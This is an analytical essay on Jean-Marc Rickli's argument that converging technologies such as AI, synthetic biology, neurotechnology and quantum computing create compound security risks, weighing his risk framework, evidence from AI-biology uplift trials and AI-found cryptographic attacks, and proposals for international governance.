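# Jean-Marc Rickli on converging emerging technologies and the GCSP's Polymath Initiative

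## Rickli's idea of convergence and his shift from threats to risks

Jean-Marc Rickli is a Swiss scholar of international security who studies how new technologies affect war and relations between states. He argues that artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, neurotechnology, quantum computing and cyber capabilities combine to create risks that assessing each one alone will miss. He is Head of Global and Emerging Risks at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), where he founded and directs the Polymath Initiative, a fellowship that brings scientists into security policy. According to the GCSP's *Dr Jean-Marc Rickli* page, he also co-chairs the Emerging Security Challenges Working Group of the Partnership for Peace Consortium, a network of defence academies and research institutes linked to NATO. He previously taught at King's College London and at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi,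 according to the World Economic Forum's *Jean-Marc Rickli* page.

The Swiss Confederation set up the GCSP as a foundation in 1995, and its governing members are 55 states and the Canton of Geneva (GCSP, 2026). It trains diplomats, officials and military officers, hosts dialogue between governments and does its own research. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) lists all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including Russia, China and the United States, as members of the centre's council. The centre was also a Swiss contribution to the Partnership for Peace, NATO's programme for cooperation with non-members, according to the GCSP's *About Us* page. Rickli likewise addresses some of his recommendations to NATO and others to states in general.

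His argument concerns five technologies:

- Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks such as recognising images, writing code or making plans, mostly by learning from data.
- Synthetic biology is the design and construction of organisms or their parts, including ones that nature has never produced.
- Neurotechnology covers devices that record or alter brain activity, among them brain-computer interfaces.
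- Quantum computing processes information in quantum states instead of ordinary bits, and a large enough machine could break much of today's encryption.
- Cyber capabilities are the means of breaking into, disrupting or defending computer networks.

### What convergence means

The most useful definition of convergence comes from the GCSP's *Impacts of AI Technological Convergence on International Security* (2025), its report on a session that Rickli moderated at the 2024 international summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The report describes convergence as a process in which technologies enable one another, change one another's course and become "hybrid systems whose impact becomes increasingly difficult to understand and predict".

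That sentence combines a definition with a prediction. The definition is that convergence is the joining of separate technologies so that each changes what the others can do, and the prediction is that people will find such hybrids hard to foresee. A particular pair of technologies could still be a case of convergence even if people easily foresaw the result.

*The Weaponization of Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on Global Risk* (2025), which Rickli wrote with his GCSP colleague Gëzim Vllasi, gives a good example of convergence. A brain scanner measures brain activity, and a learning algorithm finds patterns in data. Together they let a machine partly reconstruct what a person is looking at, which neither could do alone.

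Dual use often accompanies convergence, but it is a property of a single technology rather than a relation between several. A technology is dual-use if it can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. A gene-synthesis machine, for example, can supply a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological risk, links the two ideas on its *AI Convergence* page, where it says that AI's dual-use character can amplify that of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber technologies. This is convergence in one direction only, from AI outwards, whereas the GCSP's version also requires the other technologies to influence AI. Neuromorphic computing, the design of chips modelled on nerve cells, is one case of this return influence, since brain research changes what computers can do. For other pairs of technologies, the return influence is much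 less obvious.

Convergence also requires more than putting two technologies in the same device. For *Securing converged technologies*, a study for the British government, Dwyer and Brough (2025) interviewed 16 experts, mostly in cyber security, and held a workshop with four more. One participant imagined a phone with a quantum random number generator and AI software that scans for attacks, and remarked that the parts would be "still isolated from each other". Six others took the smartphone as the model of convergence. It combined faster chips and mobile networks with app stores, subscriptions and social media, and this changed what each of them was for.

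Dwyer and Brough also give some support to the claim about prediction. Their experts struggled to name any convergence that official strategy papers had not already listed, and none named a group of three or more technologies. The sample was small and came mostly from the researchers' own contacts, so the result is weak evidence of what biologists, for example, could foresee. It still helps Rickli's case by suggesting that specialists do have a blind spot where technologies meet, but it also suggests that asking people to look there may produce a list of the usual pairs.

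### Earlier versions of the idea

Rickli did not originate this way of thinking. In *The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks*, a report for the United Nations University, Pauwels (2019) examined what "AI convergence" would mean for the UN's conflict prevention work and proposed a UN observatory to build scenarios about it. According to a summary on the blog Think UN, she expected poorer states to be the first targets because they lack the means to secure or shape the technology. Rickli and Vllasi's article barely addresses that concern and focuses mainly on NATO. In *Emerging Technologies*, Manning (2020) of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, described a "digital synergy" of AI, robotics, biotechnology, new materials and several other fields.

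Rickli's earlier framing, in *Containing Emerging Technologies Impact on International Security* (Rickli, 2020), borrows from Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, the idea of a Fourth Industrial Revolution that fuses the physical, digital and biological. Rickli names seven building blocks, including quantum computing and neuroscience, but discusses only AI, citing lack of space. In the full text, which the Swedish think tank Frivärld (2020) printed in a collection of essays, he covers forged video, autonomous weapons and the disagreement among 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. He comes closest to describing a combined effect when he pairs forged voices with forged images, but both are uses of AI.

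Two later themes already appear briefly, though. Near the end, he notes that accidents and unintended effects can do harm, as malice can. A webinar the same year, advertised on the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI) page *Security implications of AI and other emerging technologies*, covered the spread of AI, synthetic biology and neurotechnology between states and from states to non-state actors. Both themes became part of the case for changing how security analysts work.

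### From threats to risks

Security analysts have traditionally taken a threat-based approach, identifying which actors have the capability and intention to do harm. Rickli and Vllasi want them to move to a risk-based approach and assess how likely and how severe a harm is, whoever or whatever causes it.

The difference between threats and risks is clearest when nobody intends harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Rickli and Vllasi put the cost to Fortune 500 companies at more than $5.4 billion. An analyst looking for hostile actors would have had no reason to consider CrowdStrike, but might have seen the problem by asking how many organisations depended on one supplier's updates. Rickli and Vllasi make a similar point about flash crashes, in which trading algorithms react to one another and cause prices to fall suddenly.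 They suggest that autonomous systems in a military crisis could escalate in a comparable way.

They put at least as much weight on non-state actors: terrorists, criminal groups, multinational companies and individuals with powerful tools. Their argument is less tidy here, because a terrorist group has capabilities and intentions just as a state does, so a threat analyst can simply add it to the list. Their own example of al-Qaeda's attacks of September 11, 2001, carried out with what they call rudimentary technology, shows that small groups could cause global disruption well before these tools existed. They also compare a projected $10 trillion cost of cybercrime with the $5.4 trillion that the United States spent on the war on terror between 2001 and 2020. The first figure is worldwide damage and the second is one government's spending on a response, so the comparison is of little use in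 judging which danger is larger.

The point is stronger when it rests on the number of people who can build a weapon. If only a dozen governments can, an intelligence service can study the intentions of each. It can't do that for many thousands of people, so it has to estimate how often someone is likely to try and how much damage would follow. Threat analysis remains one input among several, because capability and intention still help determine how likely a deliberate attack is. Rickli and Vllasi also accept that conventional military threats have returned since the war in Ukraine.

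They measure the size of a risk by its severity, as defined in a 2008 volume that the philosopher Nick Bostrom co-edited. Severity depends on scope (how many people, or other beings that matter morally, a disaster would affect), intensity (how badly it would affect them) and probability. They give no rule for combining the three. Multiplying them would make a one-in-a-hundred chance of a million deaths as severe as the certain loss of ten thousand lives. Most risk analysts keep severity and likelihood separate, but this measure of severity already includes probability, so anyone who weighs it against likelihood will count probability twice.

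### Catastrophe without a body count

Some researchers define catastrophic risks by death toll. Rickli and Vllasi call such thresholds arbitrary, citing one of 100 million and asking whether a disaster that kills 99 million people would fail to qualify. Any threshold on a continuous scale is arbitrary for cases close to it, but thresholds can still be useful, as speed limits are. The more serious objection, which they credit to the philosopher Toby Ord, is that a death toll can fail to reflect a disaster's effect on humanity's long-term prospects.

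They instead define these risks by the functions an entity needs, whether it is a person, a company, an alliance or a whole society. They argue that every person or organisation has "centers of gravity", functions whose loss brings collapse or death. For a human being, they list eating, drinking, breathing and sleeping. An existential risk undermines such vital functions. A catastrophic risk disrupts the key functions an entity needs to work properly.

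Whether the functional definition handles the 99 million deaths better depends on where they occur. Spread evenly over a world of more than eight billion people, they would be about 1.2% of the population, and farming, trade and government might well carry on. The deaths might then not count as a catastrophe for humanity at all under this definition, which is surely not what Rickli and Vllasi want. If the same deaths all occurred in one country of 100 million, that country would cease to function, and the definition would cover the disaster. The definition still needs to be used alongside scope because it can miss the first case.

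A bankrupt company fits more easily. It has met an existential risk if a court closes it and sells its assets, but a catastrophe if it keeps trading under court protection while it renegotiates its debts. States can also meet existential risks. When the Soviet Union lost its vital functions in 1991, this was existential for the state, which ceased to exist, but not for humanity. Most of its people went on living in fifteen successor states.

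So "existential" here is always relative to a particular entity. Bostrom and Ord use the word more narrowly. For them, an existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. One page after giving their own definition, Rickli and Vllasi use something close to this conventional sense, describing existential risks as threats of extinction or of a permanent, drastic fall in the quality of intelligent life. They don't reconcile the two senses.

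The conventional sense is not quite the same as the functional sense applied to humanity. Ord and Bostrom would count a permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe, even if people could meet their bodily needs and the species survived indefinitely. Under the functional sense, it would not count unless someone first argued that self-government is as vital to humanity as breathing is to a person. The difference matters for Rickli because he and Vllasi worry about future neurotechnology that could manipulate thought on a global scale, a harm that need not kill anyone.

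The distinction between vital and key functions is even less clear. Rickli and Vllasi say that losing either kind would lead to collapse. They may mean two sets of functions, one needed for survival and the other for proper working. In that case, a person who goes blind has lost a key function but survives, and the clause about collapse is a mistake. Or they may mean one set of functions and two degrees of damage, so that a severe asthma attack is catastrophic and suffocation is existential. The first reading fits the rest of their discussion better, but even then the boundary depends on how long a function is lost. Being unable to send invoices for a day is a nuisance for a company, but a year of it would probably put the company out of business. The functions are also hard to list. The four that Rickli and Vllasi give for human beings don't include a beating heart, and alliances and economies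 are much less well understood than human beings.

The scheme may not need a sharp line to be useful in practical planning. Its main use is to help an organisation identify the vital and key functions it should protect. Rickli and Vllasi connect this to resilience, by which they mean an organisation's ability to absorb a shock and keep working. The approach suits someone who believes that converging technologies are hard to predict and may have compounding effects, because planners do not need to know in advance which combination will cause trouble. A hospital that can treat patients for two weeks without outside power or a computer network is better prepared for a cyberattack, a storm or a bad software update.

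Resilience in this sense requires that something is left to recover. Most of the useful work against an engineered pathogen that could end the species has to come before anyone releases it. That work includes answering the old questions about intention and capability, namely who might want to build such a pathogen and whether they could.

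## How combined technologies could create risks that separate assessments miss

Rickli wants analysts to assess technologies together because he expects separate assessments to come out too low. Rickli and Vllasi make the case in a few pages, mostly about AI and synthetic biology, where they write of the "compounding effects" of combining the two. Put in order, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

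1. Technologies interact, so progress in one changes what people can do with another.
2. These interactions raise harm more than proportionally, which Rickli and Vllasi call "nonlinear risk escalation".
3. Failures spread through networks from one system to others.
4. An assessment of any single technology therefore understates the risk.

The first premise mostly restates the definition of convergence, and few people would dispute it for AI and biology. The argument depends mainly on the second. Rickli and Vllasi explain nonlinear escalation as impacts that grow out of proportion to a risk's initial probability or severity. Their example is climate change, which worsens both resource shortages and political instability. This fairly illustrates how one pressure can aggravate several problems, but climate change is not a combination of technologies. They give no case in which two technologies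 together did disproportionate harm.

The third premise is better supported but doesn't depend on convergence. The 2024 CrowdStrike failure spread around the world through one company's product. Convergence might add new connections, for instance if an otherwise unconnected hospital, port and bank all came to rely on the same AI model.

Rickli and Vllasi write that interdependence makes technologies difficult to assess in isolation. AI may help an attacker design a pathogen, and it may also help a vaccine maker respond. An assessment of synthetic biology that ignores AI leaves out both effects, so it could either overstate or understate the danger. To conclude that separate assessments understate the danger, Rickli and Vllasi would have to show that combinations help attackers more than defenders, which may be true of some pairs of technologies but not others.

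The article recommends several methods for assessing combined risks. Scenario analysis works through possible futures in detail. Network analysis maps how systems depend on one another to find the points where a failure would spread furthest. A Monte Carlo simulation runs a model thousands of times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs from a range of values, and counts how often each outcome occurs. These are standard tools, but the article doesn't apply any of them to a case.

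The main difficulty with the methods Rickli and Vllasi recommend is finding the inputs. Network analysis works in finance, one of the fields they cite, largely because banks keep records of what they owe one another. Nobody keeps a comparable record for AI and biology, and it isn't obvious whether the nodes of such a network should be laboratories, AI models or people with certain skills. A Monte Carlo simulation needs a probability for each step and some idea of how the steps are related. Rickli and Vllasi also recommend predictive models, though they warn that traditional ones often perform poorly on anything new.

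### A worked example

Simple arithmetic supports the second premise better than the climate comparison does. In a hypothetical example that is not Rickli and Vllasi's, an attacker has to complete three steps to cause a disaster. Each step has an independent 10% chance of success, so the chance of completing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose AI triples the chance of success at some or all of the steps.

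| Case | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | All three | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% | – |
| AI triples every step | 30% | 30% | 30% | 2.7% | 27 times higher |
| One step stays hard | 30% | 30% | 10% | 0.9% | 9 times higher |
| A defence cuts one step to 1% | 30% | 30% | 1% | 0.09% | slightly lower |

Three specialists, each responsible for one step, would each report correctly that AI had tripled the chance of success at that step. Because all three steps must succeed, the triplings multiply, and the overall chance becomes 27 times as high, rising from 0.1% to 2.7%. Among 1,000 attempts, the expected number of successes goes from one to 27. In general, if AI multiplies the chance at each of n steps by k, it multiplies the overall chance by kⁿ.

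So every separate assessment can be accurate while the overall picture is badly wrong. The example doesn't show that this happens in practice, and its remedy is modest, since somebody only has to multiply the three figures. That person needs to study the whole route to a disaster, but a team working only on AI could do that too.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If one step stays at 10%, perhaps because it takes manual skill that a chatbot can't supply, the rise is ninefold. A defence that cuts that step to 1% more than cancels the help AI gives with the other two. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, argues similarly in its safety documentation for the GPT-5.6 models that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers along the chain. But the chances of getting past each barrier can be multiplied together only if the barriers fail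 independently. If a single trick gets past all of them, they give no more protection than one barrier would.

The compounding also depends on the attacker's skills being independent of each other. Suppose instead that the one person in ten who can manage the first step can manage the other two as well. The chance of completing all three is then 10%, and tripling it gives 30%, with no compounding. Real attackers' skills are presumably neither fully independent nor fully linked.

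The gain is also limited because no probability can exceed 100%. A state laboratory that succeeds at each of three steps 90% of the time has a 73% chance overall, so AI could not double it. This compounding therefore helps weak attackers far more than strong ones, which fits Rickli and Vllasi's concern with non-state actors.

### AI and biology

Rickli and Vllasi argue that synthetic biology may let people recreate dangerous pathogens without a natural sample, or make existing ones deadlier or more transmissible. They introduce this danger by wrongly claiming that natural pathogens "are either lethal or viral but cannot be both", because a pathogen that was both would kill its host before spreading. Smallpox killed roughly three in ten of the people it infected and spread readily from person to person for centuries. Untreated HIV kills almost everyone it infects, but it takes years, leaving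 ample time for transmission.

The cited paper is about the trade-off hypothesis, which holds that a pathogen that harms its host faster tends to lose chances to spread, so evolution often favours an intermediate level of harm. This tendency has exceptions, some of which have arisen naturally. Natural pandemics could therefore be worse than the article implies, and the extra danger from engineering is somewhat smaller.

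*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI adds to that danger. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the making of a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without it. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

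With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their later analysis pooled all the tasks and is more useful for judging the compounding argument. In it, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold. Three independent gains of that size would multiply to nearly threefold, but they estimated a gain of only 1.32-fold for the three-task sequence. The comparison is rough because both estimates are uncertain enough to include no effect, and the "typical" task is hypothetical.

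Still, these figures show no sign of compounding, and the worked example suggests two possible reasons. The same few people may have succeeded at every task. The molecular cloning task also stayed hard, as the AI models often gave wrong answers on it and people who had them were no more likely to finish it. The trial can't show whether compounding would occur within a single project, because participants did the tasks separately.

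Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case, and models have improved since. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, an OpenAI model from June 2026 beat every previously tested model on three of four measures of biological knowledge. But the 2025 models also scored well on such tests, and their scores did not lead to laboratory success for novices.

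Protein design gives clearer evidence that the two technologies interact. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design new proteins, a task usually done with specialised software, by reasoning and writing code. According to *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets in the first round of laboratory tests, with successes for all five targets. The developers of RFdiffusion, a specialised model, had originally reported 19%. The two rates come from separate experiments, so the comparison is only rough.

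Specialised models still supplied the amino-acid sequences for these designs and selected the candidates for laboratory testing. The combination of general and specialised AI was therefore useful in biology, but the results do not measure harm. Many medicines work by binding to a target, and a professional protein company took part in the testing. In terms of the worked example, AI has improved at a design step for which experts already had good tools. The novices' trial suggests that laboratory work is harder to improve.

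### AI and neurotechnology

Rickli's boldest claims are about the brain. He and Vllasi write that mind reading is "no longer science fiction" and is within reach of military use. They predict that "mind writing" will come next, although they accept that the technology is still a long way off.

Scientists have shown less than the term "mind reading" suggests. Algorithms can reconstruct what people see, but only while they lie still inside a large brain scanner, and reconstructing an image doesn't reveal a person's intentions or secrets. As examples of writing to the brain, Rickli and Vllasi point to implants that stimulate neurons and to brain-computer interfaces that treat epilepsy. Nobody has put a chosen belief into someone's head, which would go far beyond calming a seizure. Because implants require surgery, manipulation on the global scale described in the article would probably need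 a device that works from outside the skull.

In GCSP's *Enhancing Cognitive Security and Societal Resilience to Counter Cognitive Warfare* (2025), Rickli and his colleague Tobias Knappe link these technologies to cognitive warfare, which aims to control what and how people think in order to change how they act. They argue that advances in AI and neurotechnology are greatly increasing the ability to profile individuals. Their main example is Romania's 2024 presidential election, which the constitutional court annulled after the little-known Călin Georgescu won the first round, reportedly with help from artificial accounts on platforms such as TikTok. Declassified Romanian intelligence suggested Russian interference, which Russia denies. Rickli and Knappe describe similar interference in Moldova.

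Neither case involved a brain device. Both are evidence about online influence, and Rickli and Knappe don't separate AI's contribution from what fake accounts could have done without it. Three of their four remedies also concern information: public awareness, schooling, and digital platforms that reward transparency. Only the fourth, regulation, covers brain devices, through "neurorights" that would protect a person's mental life. That balance is sensible if the present danger is disinformation, but it also suggests that neurotechnology adds little to their argument so far.

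Rickli, Knappe and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *The Brain as a Battlefield*. They write that defence uses of neurotechnology are at an even earlier stage than civilian ones, and they leave open whether the benefits will outweigh the drawbacks. They see some applications taking shape, from restoring lost functions to linking people more closely with machines. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2025), considers military use increasingly likely in the near future. Both judgements can be right, because armies sometimes adopt equipment before anyone has shown that it works well.

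This pairing could plausibly create a compound risk even without mind writing. Rickli and Vllasi note that immersive technologies and neurotechnologies together could measure a person's emotional response to what they see. If a company or government fed those measurements to an AI system, the system could adjust the content until it produced the intended reaction. Neither a headset that only measures nor a chatbot without access to the measurements could do this. Yet video platforms already learn a great deal from what people watch and skip, and Rickli and Vllasi don't estimate how much a brain signal would add.

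### AI, quantum computing and cyber capabilities

AI and cyber capabilities already overlap so much that companies routinely assess them together. OpenAI, for example, judges that its GPT-6 Astra model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. The role of quantum computing is less settled. Rickli and Vllasi accept that its military use has not yet materialised, but warn that its power to break encryption could expose everything from military communications to financial systems.

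Standards bodies have prepared for this by adopting post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Two of the main American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on hard mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its models, that solves some of these problems in quasi-polynomial time. This means the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponentially.

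In the strongest early reading, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography "are not really 'post-quantum' at all", though he added that the attack seemed impractical. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his later qualification that the computation required also rises exponentially with the lattice's rank, roughly the number of structured parts it contains. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach their higher security levels by adding such parts and keeping each one the same size, so the improvement does not apply to the way these standards increase security.

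The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, examined the attack's practical effect in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It found that the attack needs vastly more computation against the two standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. Even a roughly 300-digit number of quantum operations would fall far short. The group expects improvements but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break older systems with far fewer resources. The American standards agency, NIST (2026), also remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to move faster.

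This is a clear case of convergence, since AI found the attack and only a large quantum computer could run it. Someone who tracked only quantum hardware would have missed it, as would someone who tested AI models only for their ability to break into today's networks. But cryptographers did not miss it, and their field had spent years designing against an attacker with a quantum computer. Anthropic shared the results with several members of the review group two weeks before publication. One field already covered this combination, which counts against the claim that separate fields will overlook it, at least when the pairing is this familiar.

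The review group also mentions a less familiar connection in a footnote. OpenAI had used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture in theoretical computer science about how hard certain logic problems are. Researchers then used the refutation in attacks on structured lattices, and these attacks run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. Few assessments of AI risk would probably have listed that conjecture as a route to weaker encryption, so this example supports Rickli's case more than the famous one does.

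In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that American agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, criticises the government for not saying which kinds of encryption have the weaknesses.

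The US National Security Agency came close to officially claiming a combined risk. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a press release in which the agency called these discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", a significant threat. The word "alongside" suggests two dangers that add to the total risk. Outsiders can't tell whether each also makes the other worse, because the companies are withholding their methods.

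The review group encourages hybrids, which combine cryptographic schemes built on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. If two schemes each had an independent 10% chance of failing, both would fail 1% of the time. If AI tripled each chance to 30%, both would fail 9% of the time. In late 2026, AI did find weaknesses in some older cryptography and theoretical ones in the mathematics behind some of its replacements. Anyone who assessed each scheme alone could therefore be too confident in the pair. The review group also wants standards bodies to approve public-key systems with more varied designs, even if these are less efficient, to limit how much a single discovery could break.

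## The case against governing each technology separately

The GCSP uses the term "silo thinking" for when specialists treat a technology without regard to its wider effects, or officials make policy without regard to the technology. The term covers technology silos, which separate one technology's experts and rules from another's, as when the people who test AI models never talk to the people who inspect biology laboratories. It also covers science-policy silos, which separate those who develop a technology from those who make policy on it.

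Closing the gap between science and policy doesn't necessarily close the gap between scientific disciplines, or vice versa. A foreign ministry that hires a virologist may still miss how AI is changing her field if she knows nothing about machine learning. A biofoundry, an automated laboratory that combines biology, robotics and AI, can have the opposite problem. *Technology convergence* (2025), a chapter in the science outlook of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, presents biofoundries as places where disciplines merge. It still recommends adding ethical, legal and social analysis, which a mixed team of scientists won't necessarily supply.

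Israel's bioconvergence programme, with about $400 million in planned public money over a decade, tackles both silos by funding joint research and working with the health ministry on regulation. But the regulatory work helps companies get new foods and health products approved. Scientists and officials can work closely together without anyone looking for security risks.

### The REAIM panel's case

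The 2024 REAIM session applied these complaints to arms control. Rickli moderated, so the arguments are those of the four panelists: three fellows of his Polymath Initiative (the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, the computer scientist Barry O'Sullivan and the neural engineer Renaud Jolivet) and Simon Cleobury, the GCSP's head of arms control. The GCSP's summary doesn't attribute remarks to individuals and records no disagreement, so it is better read as the view of a group of colleagues than as a consensus of independent experts.

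The organisers started from the claim that a narrow focus on AI leaves blind spots. Neurotechnology is one example. Diplomats who discuss autonomous weapons ask how much control a human operator keeps. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), points out that a brain-computer interface could feed a soldier information from an AI system below the level of awareness. The soldier might then be unable to tell the machine's inputs from their own thoughts. That would make a rule requiring a human decision hard to apply, and someone who knew only about autonomous weapons might not see why.

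The panel also argued that AI, neurotechnology and synthetic biology lack dedicated forums in arms control. Whether this is true depends on what counts as "dedicated", since a UN group of governmental experts already discusses lethal autonomous weapons, and Britain submitted a paper on neuroscience to members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 2012. Giving each technology its own forum could create three new silos. The summary doesn't make clear whether the panel wanted one forum or several.

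The panel's last argument was that traditional disarmament treaties are poorly suited to these fields because the fields are enabling technologies, which make weapons possible or better without being weapons themselves. This is right about AI models but less so about what people make with them. The BWC bans biological agents that have no peaceful justification, whatever method produced them, so it covers a virus that someone uses AI to design as a weapon. The treaty doesn't regulate the AI model itself, which is a real gap, as the panel identified. But a ban would be a poor way to fill it, since the same model might help design vaccines.

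### What the proposals would change

The panel proposed scientific review mechanisms inside existing treaties such as the BWC, a group of scientific experts to advise on responsible use, and a large research centre for neurotechnology modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

A review mechanism inside one treaty would mainly address the science-policy silo, by giving diplomats regular scientific advice. It would do less about the technology silo. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) encourages states to watch "emerging and converging technologies relevant to the Convention" and to hear from experts in many disciplines, but also to respect the mandates of other institutions. An AI researcher could therefore warn the convention's members about a model that designs toxins, but the convention would give the members no authority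 over the model itself. This partial improvement may be enough if the warning reaches somebody who can act on it.

An expert group could cover several technologies if its members came from several fields. The neurotechnology centre would bring together neuroscientists, engineers and AI researchers, and the panel hoped it would promote responsible development and fair participation. But CERN is a research laboratory and doesn't regulate anything. A centre like it would probably speed up neurotechnology, and unless policymakers had a role in it, scientists and policymakers would still work separately.

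The panel considered current frameworks insufficient, but thought it too early to regulate neurotechnology because future advances are so uncertain. These positions can be reconciled. In the main discussion, "insufficient" referred to biosecurity, and the term covers governance in general only in the closing list of challenges. It is also consistent to want talks on neurotechnology now and binding rules later.

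The panel itself observed that some companies already use devices to monitor employees' performance or emotional state. This is a harder problem for the argument that it is "too early" to regulate, because uncertainty about future implants is a poor reason to delay rules for products employers use today.

### Whether separate rules have already failed

In the abstract of *Why converging technologies need converging international regulation* (2024), computational social scientist Dirk Helbing and ethicist Marcello Ienca say that domain-specific governance mechanisms "have become ineffective". In the body of the article, they say only that such rules are "likely to become ineffective".

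They give three reasons:

- Most rules cover one technology, as the EU's AI Act does, or one domain, such as medical devices, while converging technologies cross several.
- Official risk categories are too narrow. Regulators check a brain implant for infection and bleeding, for example, but not for unintended effects on the patient's sense of identity.
- Laws are national or regional, while the effects are global.

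Of these, only the mismatch between single-subject rules and hybrid products is an argument against separate governance itself. A medical regulator could add psychological effects to its own checks, and a European law that covered every technology would still apply only within Europe. Helbing and Ienca also cite the UN's failure to regulate autonomous weapons. But Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) note in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that states with a technological lead have broadly opposed a ban, and those states would presumably oppose it in a larger organisation too.

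The evidence for the claim comes from a rapid review of published research, based on a search that found 298 papers, including duplicates. This is a reasonable way to collect concerns, but it can't show how often existing rules have failed to prevent harm. Helbing and Ienca also rely on those rules in several of their ten recommendations. They want officials to check converging technologies for violations of the biological and chemical weapons conventions, and they suggest expanding the biological one. They would also extend cybersecurity principles to the hacking of bodies.

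Helbing and Ienca's more radical suggestion is a new organisation for converging technologies. They argue that existing international bodies should have solved most of the problems by now and haven't. An OECD working party already covers biotechnology, nanotechnology and converging technologies. Helbing and Ienca approve of it but acknowledge that it has not led to binding international rules.

The OECD chapter is more cautious, describing the empirical basis for policy on convergence as growing but "arguably still limited". This single introductory remark is mainly about how to encourage innovation, so it doesn't show that separate governance works, but it does make Helbing and Ienca's confidence look premature. The chapter also notes that several sets of rules already apply to AI-enabled synthetic biology, covering research, the use of AI and the safety of the resulting products, so the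 practical problem there may be fitting these rules together.

Military neurotechnology is a useful test because diplomats have only begun to discuss it. Mantellassi and Madziwa have some ties to Rickli's circle. Mantellassi co-wrote a 2023 GCSP paper on neurotechnology with him, and Jolivet commented on earlier versions of the primer. Even so, their survey finds a good deal of overlap with existing rules and talks, as well as gaps.

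| Existing rules or talks | What they already address | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| UN Human Rights Council and UNESCO | Human rights and ethics | Most questions about military use |
| Export controls | Early American and European work on controlling neurotechnology | Which devices to restrict without hindering medicine |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Human control and legal responsibility | Operators linked to weapons through brain-computer interfaces |
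| International talks on cyber security | Malicious activity in computer networks | Attacks on devices connected to the brain |
| Biological and chemical weapons conventions | Some uses of neuroscience, including chemicals that act on the nervous system | Devices that act on the brain with electricity or magnetism |

The gap for electrical and magnetic devices is an inference from the scope of the two conventions; the other entries follow the primer. This much overlap counts against the claim that separate regimes have become ineffective. But several of the gaps are where two subjects meet, as Rickli would expect. Mantellassi and Madziwa leave open whether states should add neurotechnology to existing talks or try a new approach.

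### Specialised bodies, central bodies and coordination

Expertise and legal powers are hard to rebuild, which is a strong reason to keep governance specialised. The organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, laboratories and a mandate from its members. A new body for converging technologies would start with none of these. The argument is weaker in biology, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system to preserve.

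Broad regimes can also be slow and vague. Cihon and colleagues used the history of trade and environmental agreements to examine whether AI needs a central international organisation. They considered AI alone, so their lessons apply to several technologies only by analogy. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut among 125 parties. Wide membership can also weaken commitments. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations few so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

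But specialised talks can be just as slow. Negotiations on a protocol to strengthen the BWC stopped in 2001, and members did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022, according to Richard Guthrie's reports from Geneva, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026).

Cihon and colleagues' best example of the harm that separate regimes can do is the Montreal Protocol, which encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, so specialists had eased one environmental problem while worsening another, and states took almost three decades to agree on a correction. This is close to the kind of failure that Rickli fears, but states corrected it by amending the ozone treaty, without merging that treaty into the climate regime.

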